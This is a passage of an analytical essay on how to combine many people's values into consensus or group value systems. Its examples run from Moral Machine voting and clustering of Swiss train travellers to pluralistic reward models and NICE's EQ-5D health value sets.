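When countries are weighted equally, religiosity ranks above permissiveness at every p, though only narrowly at p = 1. When they are weighted by population, large countries such as Germany, France and Britain put permissiveness ahead until religiosity overtakes it at p = 3. With population weights, the consensus on same-sex parents is favourable at p = 1 but slightly unfavourable at p = 2. Divorce gets a positive score in every version.

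The easiest number in the table to interpret is 0.495. It is the mean weighted by population, so about 49.5% of all the people in these countries find religion important. The figure of 0.580 is much less informative, because it is the midpoint between Georgia, where 94% find religion important, and the Czech Republic, where 22% do. The shares in the other 32 countries could change without affecting it, as long as they stayed between 22% and 94%.

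Population stops mattering at p = ∞ because Lera-Leri and colleagues raise each country's distance to the power p before multiplying it by the country's weight, then take the p-th root of the total. A country with 20 times the population of another therefore counts 20 times as much at p = 1 but only 20^(1/10), or 1.35, times as much at p = 10. Salas-Molina and colleagues multiply by the weight before raising to the power, so population still counts at p = ∞. Two teams could therefore each compute an "egalitarian" consensus weighted by population and get different results.

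### Averaging a million voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) had already built a single model from far more people. The model used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 each. They wanted to let a self-driving car settle a dilemma by something like a vote when it can't avoid an accident and no law covers the choice.

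The method first estimates how much weight each visitor gives to features such as the number of victims and their ages. It then averages everyone's weights into one summary model (the p = 2 case). When the car faces a dilemma, it uses this model to predict how people would rank the available options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under their model. The option with the highest average score wins or ties for first under Borda's rule, plurality voting (where the option with the most first places wins) and most other common rules. This does not contradict Condorcet and Arrow, because the vote takes place after the averaging. The summary model represents the public as one set of weights plus random error, so its voters differ only by chance. Voting rules produce different winners mainly when the population contains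 groups that really disagree, and the averaging has already removed those groups.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) model how this averaging affects a minority. They assume two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights, and calculate how often the averaged weights produce the minority's choice when the groups disagree. The following figures come from applying their model to a minority of 30%.

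| How often the groups disagree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 1 choice in 6 | 30% |
| 1 choice in 2 | 26% |
| 5 choices in 6 | 13% |

The minority gets close to its fair share when the groups mostly agree, but much less when they mostly disagree. When the groups' weights are strongly opposed, averaging cancels most of what the minority wants, and the average points nearly the same way as the majority's weights. If the groups can misreport their weights, the majority does better still. Feffer and colleagues found that there isn't always a stable outcome, in which neither group would gain by changing its report, but whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

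Their model is extreme, since real groups aren't uniform and a million website visitors are unlikely to coordinate their lies. But the Moral Machine data provide some evidence too. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared a model trained on everyone's combined data with several voting rules. The trained model performed much like approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins each time. This suggests that it leans towards majority opinion.

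Picking one person at random for each decision and following that person's weights would give every group a proportional share of the decisions, and nobody would gain by lying. Feffer and colleagues mention this option, but it has never been popular, and a car maker seems unlikely to adopt it.

### Who should choose p?

The data can't determine the right value of p. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest calculating the consensus for many values of p and finding the transition point, where the result is equally far from the two extremes. This point was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data, so the same p can lean towards the majority in one survey and towards outliers in another. Both can happen within one survey, because the groundings and the priorities have separate transition points. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that any p other than 1, 2 and ∞ is hard to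 interpret.

Their own solution is to add up the distances for several values of p. In a simple sum, the p = 1 distance dominates, because a total over many disagreements is much larger than the single largest one (184 against 4 in their test). They therefore divide each distance by the best score achievable on that distance alone. They tested this on seven users of a forest near Lycksele, Sweden, who had compared five criteria for managing it.

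| Setting | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| p = 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| p = ∞ | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| p = 1 and p = ∞ together | 1.13 | 4.00 |

The combination reduces the largest disagreement as much as p = ∞ does, while barely increasing anyone else's. Many solutions have a largest disagreement of 4, and p = ∞ alone treats them as equally good. The computer happened to return one that suited most people badly, and adding p = 1 selects a much better one. This is probably worth doing whenever p = ∞ is used. It wouldn't help with the Dutch grounding, though, where every entry has both a yes and a no, which leaves 0.5 as the only solution.

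Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, prefer to let the people concerned choose p. They used the 2016 European Social Survey, with two values (tradition and hedonism) and one policy (an EU-wide benefit scheme). They inferred which principle people favoured from a question on whether differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. They counted agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian, and combining the answers gave p = 2.5.

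Each country's vote then went to whichever of five consensus value systems was closest to its own. The one with p = 2.5 came first with 10 of the 23 votes, ahead of the transition point (p = 2.2) with 7. But the choice made very little difference here, since all five gave tradition a weight between 0.35 and 0.37, and their support for the benefit scheme ranged from −0.02 to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Countries were also typically further from the winner (a median distance of 0.114) than from the transition point's consensus (0.062). The transition point won seven of eight tests with invented preferences about principles. The new method won only when people's principles closely matched their values.

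Trevorrow and Ajmeri reply that these tests measure closeness to people's values and ignore their views on principles, which were the reason for surveying them. That is a reasonable defence, but the survey question doesn't measure those views very well, because someone can want small differences in income and still think the majority should decide about tradition. Combining people's views on p also requires a p, which creates a regress. Trevorrow and Ajmeri try a range of values for p and average the results, and they admit that this leaves some bias. They also assume that people answer without considering their own advantage, although anyone with unusual values has an obvious reason to vote for p = ∞.

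### Matching decisions instead of values

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a different kind of distance. Under what they call minimal decision divergence, two value systems are close if they lead to similar decisions, however different their weights are. For a participatory budget, a program would work out which projects each citizen's value system would fund, then search for the value system whose list of projects is most similar to everyone's.

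Nadia and Piet both wanted to close the town centre to cars, for opposite reasons, but averaging their value systems led to rejecting the plan. A method that matches decisions would produce a value system that favours the plan, because both of them do.

However, many value systems support the plan, including Nadia's and Piet's, and they would lead to different decisions on the next proposal. The method needs a long list of decisions to narrow them down, and the result depends on which decisions are on the list. The result may also describe people's values badly, as when a single value system predicted Swiss travellers' choices well by putting almost all its weight on comfort. If all the decisions are known in advance, a city could vote on them instead. The method would be most useful for decisions nobody has thought of yet, but those are the hardest to test it on.

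In 2025 this was still a proposal. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say they put the principle into practice by limiting how far a consensus may move from each person's grounding and weights. But small changes in weights can still reverse a decision. Someone who weights safety at 0.51 and tradition at 0.49 will choose a purely safe option over a purely traditional one, but swapping those weights in the consensus reverses the choice.

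### The case for a compromise that people can check

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Súdwest-Fryslân will have one energy policy even if its residents disagree, and somebody's values will shape it. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that combining people's opinions is a sensible substitute for agreed principles, because society can't wait for philosophers to settle on the right ones. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) adds that a transparent procedure lets people see how much weight their values received. A resident who disagrees with a published consensus can point to the number that seems wrong, which is much harder with a minister's judgement or a chatbot's reward model.

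Abia Alonso and colleagues list some practical advantages of computing a consensus with a formula over asking citizens to deliberate. A formula is fast, gives the same result for the same data, and isn't subject to groupthink. It can also include people who never attend meetings. The researchers cite a study in which a budget that balanced participants' votes against the wider society's values satisfied both voters and non-voters.

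I think this argument is sound up to a point, and it is strongest for p = 2, because most people understand an average and can check one. But the procedure is transparent only if its makers publish the choices behind it along with the final numbers. A headline saying that Europeans value religiosity above permissiveness would accurately describe one column of the European results, but readers would need the other column to learn that this ranking depends on giving Georgia as much weight as Germany.

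## Do several group value systems represent people better than one?

A single consensus can suit nobody, as it did for the three friends choosing between a car and car sharing. An alternative is to give a population several value systems and match each person to the closest one. This should represent people better almost by definition, but it is harder to tell how much better and whether the groups are real.

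### One grounding, several sets of weights

In 2025 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed defining a society's value system as one grounding that everybody shares, a value system for each group built on that grounding, and a list of who belongs to which group. The number of groups can range from one to the number of people. Not every society has a shared grounding, but when one does, its groups can be compared because a weight of 0.7 on comfort means the same thing in each.

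Representativeness alone would favour one group per person, so they add a second measure. They call it conciseness, though "distinctness" would be clearer. For each pair of groups, they calculate the share of comparisons on which the two value systems disagree, and the lowest of these shares is the distinctness of the whole set. They then look for the groups with the highest value of

distinctness / (1 − representativeness)

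Suppose two groups have a distinctness of 0.40 and a representativeness of 0.80. Dividing distinctness by one minus representativeness gives a score of 2.0. Adding a third group nearly identical to one of them might raise representativeness to 0.82 but would cut distinctness to, say, 0.05, lowering the score to about 0.3.

The grounding takes priority over both measures, and it should first agree as closely as possible with people's judgements about each value separately. Those judgements usually leave some freedom in choosing the grounding, as an example from the paper shows (the value names are added here). Of three routes, A is the best for comfort and the worst for cost, B is the reverse, and C is second on both. A traveller prefers A to B and B to C.

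| | Comfort | Cost | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Route B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Route C, first grounding | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Route C, second grounding | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

Both groundings rank the routes correctly on each value, but under the second, C's total always lies between A's and B's, so no weights can put C last. The program therefore uses people's overall choices to help determine the grounding. This improves the fit, but the choices then shape the grounding that is supposed to explain them.

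### How the program forms groups

To estimate a group's weights, the program needs to know who belongs to it, and to decide who belongs, it needs the weights. The solution is to alternate, as in the method of Chakraborty and colleagues:

1. Start with random weights and a random grounding.
2. Assign each person to the value system that reproduces most of their choices.
3. Adjust the weights and the grounding to fit those choices better, while pushing the two most similar groups apart. If the grounding now fits people's judgements about a value less well than before, increase the penalty for getting that value wrong.
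4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose one group starts with most of its weight on time and another with most on cost. A traveller who took the faster route five times out of nine joins the first group. If the other members nearly always take the faster route, step 3 raises that group's weight on time. The traveller may then fit the second group better and move to it.

This procedure can get stuck because it only makes small improvements to existing groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore keep several candidate solutions, make occasional random changes such as adding or removing a group, and continue with the better results.

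### The Swiss travellers in three groups

They tested the method on the 3,492 choices that 388 people made in the Swiss train survey. One value system, as mentioned earlier, reproduced 80.7% of the average person's choices. Two reproduced 81.5%, and three reproduced 84.5%. The three groups looked like this, averaged over ten runs:

| Group's main value | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | On business | Shopping |
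|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |

Using three groups instead of one raises accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, or about one extra correct choice for every three travellers. This removes about a fifth of the errors.

The gain probably went mostly to a minority. The single value system put nearly all its weight on comfort, much like the largest group's. If it fitted that group as well as the group's own value system does, it must have reproduced only about 69% of the choices of the other 126 people. With groups of their own, they got about 80%. On this rough estimate, a third of the travellers gained about one choice in nine and the rest gained almost nothing. (It is rough because the program learned a new grounding each time.)

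Part of the gain is also automatic. If every traveller had tossed a coin for all nine choices, any single value system would match about 50% of the choices. Two value systems that always disagree would match 64% if a program gave each traveller whichever fit better, even though the choices reflect no values. Testing the groups on choices that weren't used to fit them would show whether the gain is more than this, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report no such test for the train survey. On the other hand, they fitted the single value system for about five times as many rounds as any one set of groups, which may have made the groups look worse than they are.

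### The grounding mattered more than the groups

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote the grounding judgements themselves from the features of the routes, rather than asking travellers what they meant by comfort or efficiency. For instance, a cheaper route always counted as more cost-efficient. The learned grounding matched these judgements 100% of the time, which shows that the program learned the researchers' definitions, but not that travellers share them.

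The supplement to the paper reports several other versions of the experiment, which differ in how strictly the program had to respect those definitions.

| How the program treated the grounding | Groups | Agreement with the researchers' definitions | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned it first, then kept it fixed | 1 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Main method | 1 | 100% | 80.7% |
| Main method | 3 | 100% | 84.5% |
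| Weaker penalty for departing from the definitions | 1 | 83% | 89.5% |
| Weaker penalty for departing from the definitions | 3 | 87% | 86.4% |
| Ignored values and simply scored routes | 1 | About 50% or less | 96.4% |

Going from one group to three raised the score by 3.8 points. Relaxing the value definitions raised it by 8.8 points with a single group, and dropping them raised it by 15.7. So the freedom to redefine the values affected the score much more than the number of groups did.

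Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the last row that travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. That could be true, but memorisation seems at least as likely, because it is hard to believe that a single scoring rule captures 96% of what 388 people want. Their networks contain roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers, and each traveller saw different pairs of routes, so the networks could match many of the 3,492 choices by giving individual routes whatever scores fit the choices.

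### Groups of people or groups of trips?

The last two columns of the table above give the best evidence that the Swiss groups reflect real differences between travellers. The program had no data on why people were travelling, yet about 20 of the 88 people in the time group (23%) were on business, when the 9% rate among all travellers would predict about eight. Shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample, but that result rests on only about six people.

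However, this pattern also suggests that the groups partly separate types of trips rather than types of people. Someone who travels for work on Tuesday and goes shopping on Saturday might belong to the time group on Tuesday and the cost group on Saturday. The time group's average income is also about 10% above the whole sample's, and the cost group's is about 9% below. A high weight on cost may therefore reflect someone's income more than their values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest making value systems adapt to context in future work, which would help with the differences between trips but not with the differences in income.

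### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The 2026 extension by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applies the same idea to sequences of decisions. It learns a reward for each value and a way of behaving for each group. As it learns, it also generates new sequences of behaviour, which people compare overall and on each value.

All the people in the tests were simulated, so the researchers at least knew the right answer. They also scored the results on comparisons they had kept out of the initial data.

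| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity (saving lives at all costs) | Achievement, safety, comfort |
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| True value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found in ten runs | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences reproduced | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Preferences reproduced by the 2025 algorithm | 91.5% | 77.1% |

Some caution about the Swiss result seems justified, because the older algorithm did much worse on unfamiliar comparisons between drivers (last row).

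The drivers' results also show that the program can score well without finding the right number of groups. About five value systems reproduced 90.8% of the preferences of a population that had 14. This is partly deliberate, since the program merges two groups if none of their weights differs by more than 0.05. It's also partly unavoidable, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour, as they did in some runs for two value systems that the program had kept separate.

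The method is far from ready for use with real people. Under the published settings, 11 of the firefighters answer three questions about each of 300 pairs of sequences, and this is repeated 400 times. That is about 88,000 pairs for each firefighter. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they need to reduce the number of questions.

### Letting people refuse an agreement

In these methods, the researcher sets a maximum number of groups and the program puts everybody in one of them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead start from how far each person would accept a group's grounding differing from their own, with a separate tolerance for the weights. Two people can link up only if their differences are within both people's tolerances. Each person's views then shift a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while their original view pulls them back. Links break when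 people's views are too far apart, and new ones form when they come close. The people who remain connected, directly or through others, become a group with one agreed value system.

People give ground less easily on values that matter to them. If d is how far a mark moves from the one a person gave, and w is the weight they put on that value, the loss is

(d / (1 − w))²

Tom gives safety a weight of 0.6, and Inga gives it 0.2. Moving a safety mark by one point creates a loss of about 6.3 units for Tom and about 1.6 for Inga. If Tom gave the car a 3 for safety and Inga gave it a 6, they would settle on 3.6, because Tom's loss per point is about four times Inga's.

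However, the rule can still move people further than they tolerate, because it compares their current positions with each other's and not with their own starting points. Suppose five people start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some scale, and each tolerates a difference of 1.5. Each can link only to their immediate neighbours, but those links connect all five, and they converge on 3. The people who started at 1 and 5 have then moved by 2, more than they said they would accept. A final check against each person's original view would fix this.

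In the experiments, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of participants and tested four tolerance levels, applying each level to everyone. Participants did not state their own tolerances.

| Share of distances within the tolerance | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among 36 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 | 11 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 |
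| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The 45 Dutch groups consisted of one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the division into eight groups, which the losses suggest people found nearly as acceptable. They worked out how each group's value system would rank the energy policies, and the policy of becoming the country's sustainable energy provider came first in two groups and last in another. Participants had given that policy fewer than 5 of their 100 points on average, so it would be useful to know how many people were in the two groups that ranked it first. The paper doesn't give the groups' sizes or compare the rankings with the points that their members had assigned.

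When the countries were split into two groups, most of Eastern Europe joined Italy and Portugal in a more religious group, and most of Western Europe formed a more permissive one. The paper reports that the religious group was more favourable towards both divorce and same-sex parents. This would be very surprising, and it is more likely that the labels were swapped.

Individual losses were generally smaller with several group value systems than with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because a smaller group's value system can be closer to its members' values, and the comparison used the measure of loss that the new method was designed to reduce.

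### Would any population split into groups?

A clustering program will find groups even where there are none. Suppose people's weights on safety are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Splitting this population into halves removes 75% of the variance, and splitting it into thirds removes 89%. These reductions would look impressive in a paper even though the population has no distinct groups. In the split into halves, someone with a weight of 0.49 is much closer to someone at 0.51 than to most of their own group.

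The Swiss travellers may be a population of this kind. Apollo's two-group model of the same choices split them almost evenly, rather than into groups of 262, 88 and 38. Apollo's model with no groups fitted better, giving the choices people made a typical probability of 66%, compared with 64% for the two-group model. This suggests that the data don't require groups, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

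Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a component that predicts people's comparisons well may not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. They recommend checking whether the same groups appear when researchers resample the people, whether the groups predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything beyond simple facts such as age or a few earlier answers. The Swiss groups had similar sizes in all ten runs, but every run used the same 388 people, so this tested only whether the sizes depended on the algorithm's random starting point.

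The number of groups is also a choice. In the Swiss study, the program used as many groups as the researchers allowed, at every maximum from 2 to 12. Two groups did best on the researchers' own formula, but they sensibly chose three because two had barely improved representativeness. In the Dutch study, the number depends on the tolerance, and no fact about the participants makes 50% the right level.

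Even a well-chosen group can hide a minority. If 90 members give comfort a weight of 0.9 and ten give it 0.2, the group's average is 0.83, which describes the 90 quite well and the ten very badly. The tolerance method would probably leave those ten outside the group. They would then have an accurate value system of their own, but someone else would decide whether to consider it.

### Keeping the whole distribution

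Researchers can also try to preserve the pattern of disagreement without sorting people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues against clustering because people's preferences may be too fluid for stable groups, small clusters have too little data, and large ones can hide differences among their members. It proposes a small set of scoring models, each representing a consistent point of view. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, models with about 70% of the total weight should score that answer higher.

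Using several models avoids the earlier problem in which 51 people ranked A above B above C and 49 ranked B above C above A. A pooled model was off by 18 percentage points on every comparison, while two models with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 match them all exactly. A set of models can also reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle, which no single score can.

But the models in the set don't necessarily match the views of actual people, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of A, B and C. Half of them might rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, making B everyone's second choice. Or half might rank B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, making A everyone's second choice. Someone looking for a compromise should pick B in the first population and A in the second, but the comparisons are the same in both.

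A close match to the overall distribution can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people choose A and another in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' shares gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall share of 50%. If the true shares of three answers are 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% is only ten points off, but it leaves out the view held by one person in ten.

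A distribution is most useful when no single answer is needed. Halpern and colleagues note that if a chatbot draws on different models in the set each time, its answers stay varied over repeated use, which is valuable in creative work. A distribution is less attractive when a person asks one important question, because the answer depends on which model is used.

### One value system per person

Giving everyone a value system of their own would represent people best, but there is often too little data to estimate one for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares ways of grouping a robot's users when each has given little feedback. Pooling users' feedback within each group while forming the groups worked better than fitting a model to each user and then grouping the models, because errors in the individual models carried over into the groups. The advantage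 persisted as the number of groups grew. The paper presents this joint approach as new, as far as its authors know, but Chakraborty and colleagues used a very similar one in 2024.

Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fall between group models and fully separate individual models. These methods treat each person as a mixture of a few components that everyone shares, so a handful of answers is enough to estimate a person's mixture. A value system with a shared grounding already has this structure. With three values and weights that sum to one, each traveller has only two unknown numbers, and nine choices can provide useful information about them. Hierarchical estimation, described earlier, can handle the remaining uncertainty. If researchers trust the shared grounding, it isn't clear why they need groups, except to make the results easier to read.

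A city council can discuss three value systems but not 876, which is a legitimate reason to use a few group systems. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting individuals accurately doesn't by itself show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Someone still has to summarise the individual models to describe the population as a whole.

### When the groups have to share a decision

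Separate value systems work best when people can have separate outcomes. A travel app could suggest comfortable routes to one person and cheap ones to another. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if the groups live apart. They also mention using the groups to target marketing and election campaigns. Some participants in a public consultation might not welcome that use.

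But a railway has only one timetable. If the three Swiss groups each had one vote on it, the time and cost groups could together outvote the comfort group, although they contain only 126 of the 388 travellers. Wu and Bodhwani warn that when every component counts equally, splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence without any change in what people think. If the comfort group were split in two, for example, the vote would be tied.

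Weighting each group's vote by its size avoids this. But the comfort group has 68% of the travellers, so it would win every vote. The timetable would then follow a value system much like the single one that reproduced 80.7% of choices.

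## What happens when an institution adopts one set of values for everyone?

A health service faces the railway's problem every day. Money that the NHS in England spends on a migraine drug can't also pay for a cancer drug, so somebody has to weigh fewer headaches against extra months of life. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does much of this work, advising the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost. It relies on a value set, a single set of numbers meant to reflect what the British public cares about in health. More than 30 countries have similar value sets, which are probably the most influential aggregate value systems in official use.

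### Five questions and one number

The EQ-5D is a questionnaire that asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, offers three answers to each question (no problems, some problems or extreme problems), which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. A 2009 version offers five answers and so has 3,125 states. Researchers write each state as five digits, so 11131 on the original version means extreme pain and no other problems.

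A value set gives every health state a number, where 1 means full health, 0 means being dead and negative numbers mean worse than being dead. The five dimensions work much like values. Patients report their health on each one, and the public supplies the weights.

Multiplying the number by the years a patient spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A treatment that lifts someone from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years adds 2 QALYs. If it costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment, each QALY costs £30,000. NICE now sets its usual limit at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

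### Trading years of life for health

Interviewers use a task called the time trade-off to find out how bad people think a health state is. Suppose Gwen imagines living for ten years in some state and then dying. The interviewer offers her a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until she finds the two options equally good. If that length is seven years, the state is worth 7/10, or 0.7, to her.

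If Gwen would rather die at once than live in the state, the interviewer switches to a second version of the task, described in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago*. This version adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. If she is indifferent between those 20 years and six years in full health, then 10 + 10v = 6, so the state's value v is −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state.

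Everyone's scale sets full health at 1 and dead at 0. This builds in an interpersonal comparison, because it treats the difference between full health and being dead as equally important to everyone.

Nobody can value 3,125 states in one interview. For the newest British value set, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults, who valued ten states each. Together they covered 102 states, and a regression model filled in the other 3,023. In its simplest form, such a model is

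value = 1 − (deduction for mobility) − (deduction for self-care) − … − (deduction for anxiety or depression)

With five answers to each question, there are 20 deductions to estimate from the interviews. Rowen and colleagues used a version called a random-effects Tobit model. It allows for people who give low values to everything, and for answers cut off at the bottom of the scale, since someone who answers −1 might have gone lower.

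The original British value set, which Paul Dolan published in 1997, starts at 1 and subtracts 0.081 for any problem and a further 0.386 for extreme pain. It also subtracts 0.269 once if one or more answers are extreme. Extreme pain alone therefore has a value of 1 − 0.081 − 0.386 − 0.269 = 0.264.

### Britain's three value sets

Dolan's numbers came from interviews with about 3,000 people in 1993. NICE was still using them in 2026, largely because of a dispute over their intended replacement.

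| | UK, 1997 | England, 2018 | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | About 3,000 | 996 | 1,200 |
| Answers per question | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Task | Time trade-off | Time trade-off, and choices between states | Time trade-off |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

The set for England, published in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), rated illness as much less bad than Dolan's had, with only 5.1% of states below zero compared with over a third before. The health department commissioned an independent review, which criticised how interviewers had conducted some of the time trade-offs and how the model handled inconsistent answers. The set's developers published a defence, and the criticisms remain contested. NICE declined to use the set and called for a new study. In the meantime, it converted patients' answers on the newer questionnaire into scores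 on the old value set.

The interviews for the new study took place in 2023, and an independent team checked the data as they came in. In April 2026, NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) proposed adopting the resulting value set, and since 27 August 2026 NICE has required it for its standard analyses of treatments for adults. NICE doesn't plan to reopen old decisions just because the values have changed.

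Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same 7,169 adults' answers with both of the newer sets. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the UK set and 0.885 with the England set. But among people who called their own health very bad, the average was 0.243 with the UK set and 0.313 with the England set, mainly because the UK set subtracts more for severe pain. The institution's choice of set therefore matters even though the population averages are close, because very ill people have the most at stake in NICE's decisions.

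Brouwer, who advised NICE during the dispute, pointed out that no gold standard exists for judging which set of values is right. Reviewers can find careless interviews or a badly chosen model, but they have no independent measurement of the public's values to compare with the result.

### Who gains and who loses

In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran the economic models behind 39 of NICE's past decisions, replacing the 1997 values with the 2026 ones. The table gives NICE's summary of the median changes.

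| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +14% | −12% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +10% | −9% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | 11 | −37% | +59% |

The new value set gives most health states higher values and narrows the gaps between them. Suppose a patient's state rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when NICE switches sets, and the better state that a drug would produce rises from 0.80 to 0.84 (these numbers are invented). Keeping the patient alive for another year without the drug's improvement is now worth 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.50, but a year of the improvement itself is worth 0.19 instead of 0.30. If the drug cost £20,000 per QALY under the old set, the same drug at the same price now costs about £32,000 per QALY.

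The medicines in the last row treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis and sleep apnoea. NICE accepts that the change could disadvantage some disabled people, including people with multiple sclerosis, but notes that the 59% comes from only 11 results. Most of the treatments also had very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down. NICE doesn't expect much effect on patients' access. But in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association, reports that the association's own check of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose some medicines or have restricted access to them. The industry has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though its check and NICE's found the same pattern.

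It is harder to say how many funding decisions would change. Biz and colleagues report changes in the cost per QALY but not in the resulting decisions, and their published figures exclude the confidential discounts that companies give the NHS. Repeating the analysis with those discounts produced the same general pattern.

NICE argues that the new numbers reflect what people care about today, which is partly true. Anxiety, depression and usual activities count for more than they did in the 1990s, while mobility and self-care count for less. But OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from a health economics research institute, notes that the questionnaire and the interview method changed too. The statistical model also changed. Under Dolan's set, a treatment that turned a patient's only extreme problem into a moderate one gained 0.269 just from removing the one-off deduction.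 Some pairs of health states rank in the opposite order in the two sets, so the same change in a patient's health can count as an improvement in one and a deterioration in the other. A migraine patient whose treatment now looks like poor value can't tell how much of this comes from a change in the public's values.

### The mean or the median?

Even if the interviews were perfect, an institution would still have to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five people value a health state at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5. The mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.8. A treatment costs £60,000 and restores patients in that state to full health for ten years.

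| Value of the state | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (two people) | 1 | £60,000 |
| 0.8 (also the median) | 2 | £30,000 |
| 0.2 | 8 | £7,500 |
| −0.5 | 15 | £4,000 |
| Mean, 0.46 | 5.4 | £11,111 |

The treatment is very cost-effective if the institution uses the mean, but only borderline if it uses the median. The order reverses for a drug that keeps patients alive for another year without curing the condition. That year is worth 0.46 QALYs by the mean and 0.8 by the median. Using the lower value for life with the condition therefore helps patients whom doctors can cure but harms those whom they can only keep alive.

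Real answers are spread out in much the same way. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences*, describe 443 people's values for a health state with severe pain and severe difficulty with usual activities. The mean was 0.38, the median was 0.50 and the most common answer was 1.00. People who answered 1.00 wouldn't give up any time to avoid the state. More than a third of the answers were exactly −1, 0, 0.5 or 1. A latent class model might well find groups in data like these, but some of the clustering probably comes from people rounding their answers.

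Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, reanalysed 735 people's answers from the original British study. On a scale where full health is 1, the mean value for living with extreme pain but no other health problem was 0.24 and the median was 0.43, and 58% of people wanted a value above the mean. Switching from the mean to the median would cut the yearly benefit of ending the pain from 0.76 to 0.57 QALYs. A painkiller that now costs £30,000 per QALY would then cost £40,000 per QALY, which is over NICE's limit.

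Using the mean is standard practice, but Devlin and colleagues found almost no discussion of why it should be. They suggest starting with principles borrowed from democracy, such as respecting the majority's view, giving each person equal weight and excluding as few people as possible. The mean can conflict with the first of these, because a few people with extreme views can shift it greatly. In one experiment, a small group rated severe illness so low that their values approached negative infinity. If the fifth person in the example above had answered −5 instead of −0.5, the mean would have fallen to −0.44. The floor of −1 prevents this, but the mean then depends partly on where researchers set the floor.

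Road safety has the same difficulty. A 1985 study by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Answers to one question implied that preventing a death was worth £1.43 million by the mean and £500,000 by the median. The researchers worried that using the mean would let a minority who cared intensely impose their valuation on "an unwilling majority", and thought there might be a democratic case for the median.

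The median has a defect of its own, however, which Schneider calls the median health state paradox. Three people value two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Change from state 2 to state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.65 | 0.44 | +0.21 |
| Second person | 0.94 | 0.83 | +0.11 |
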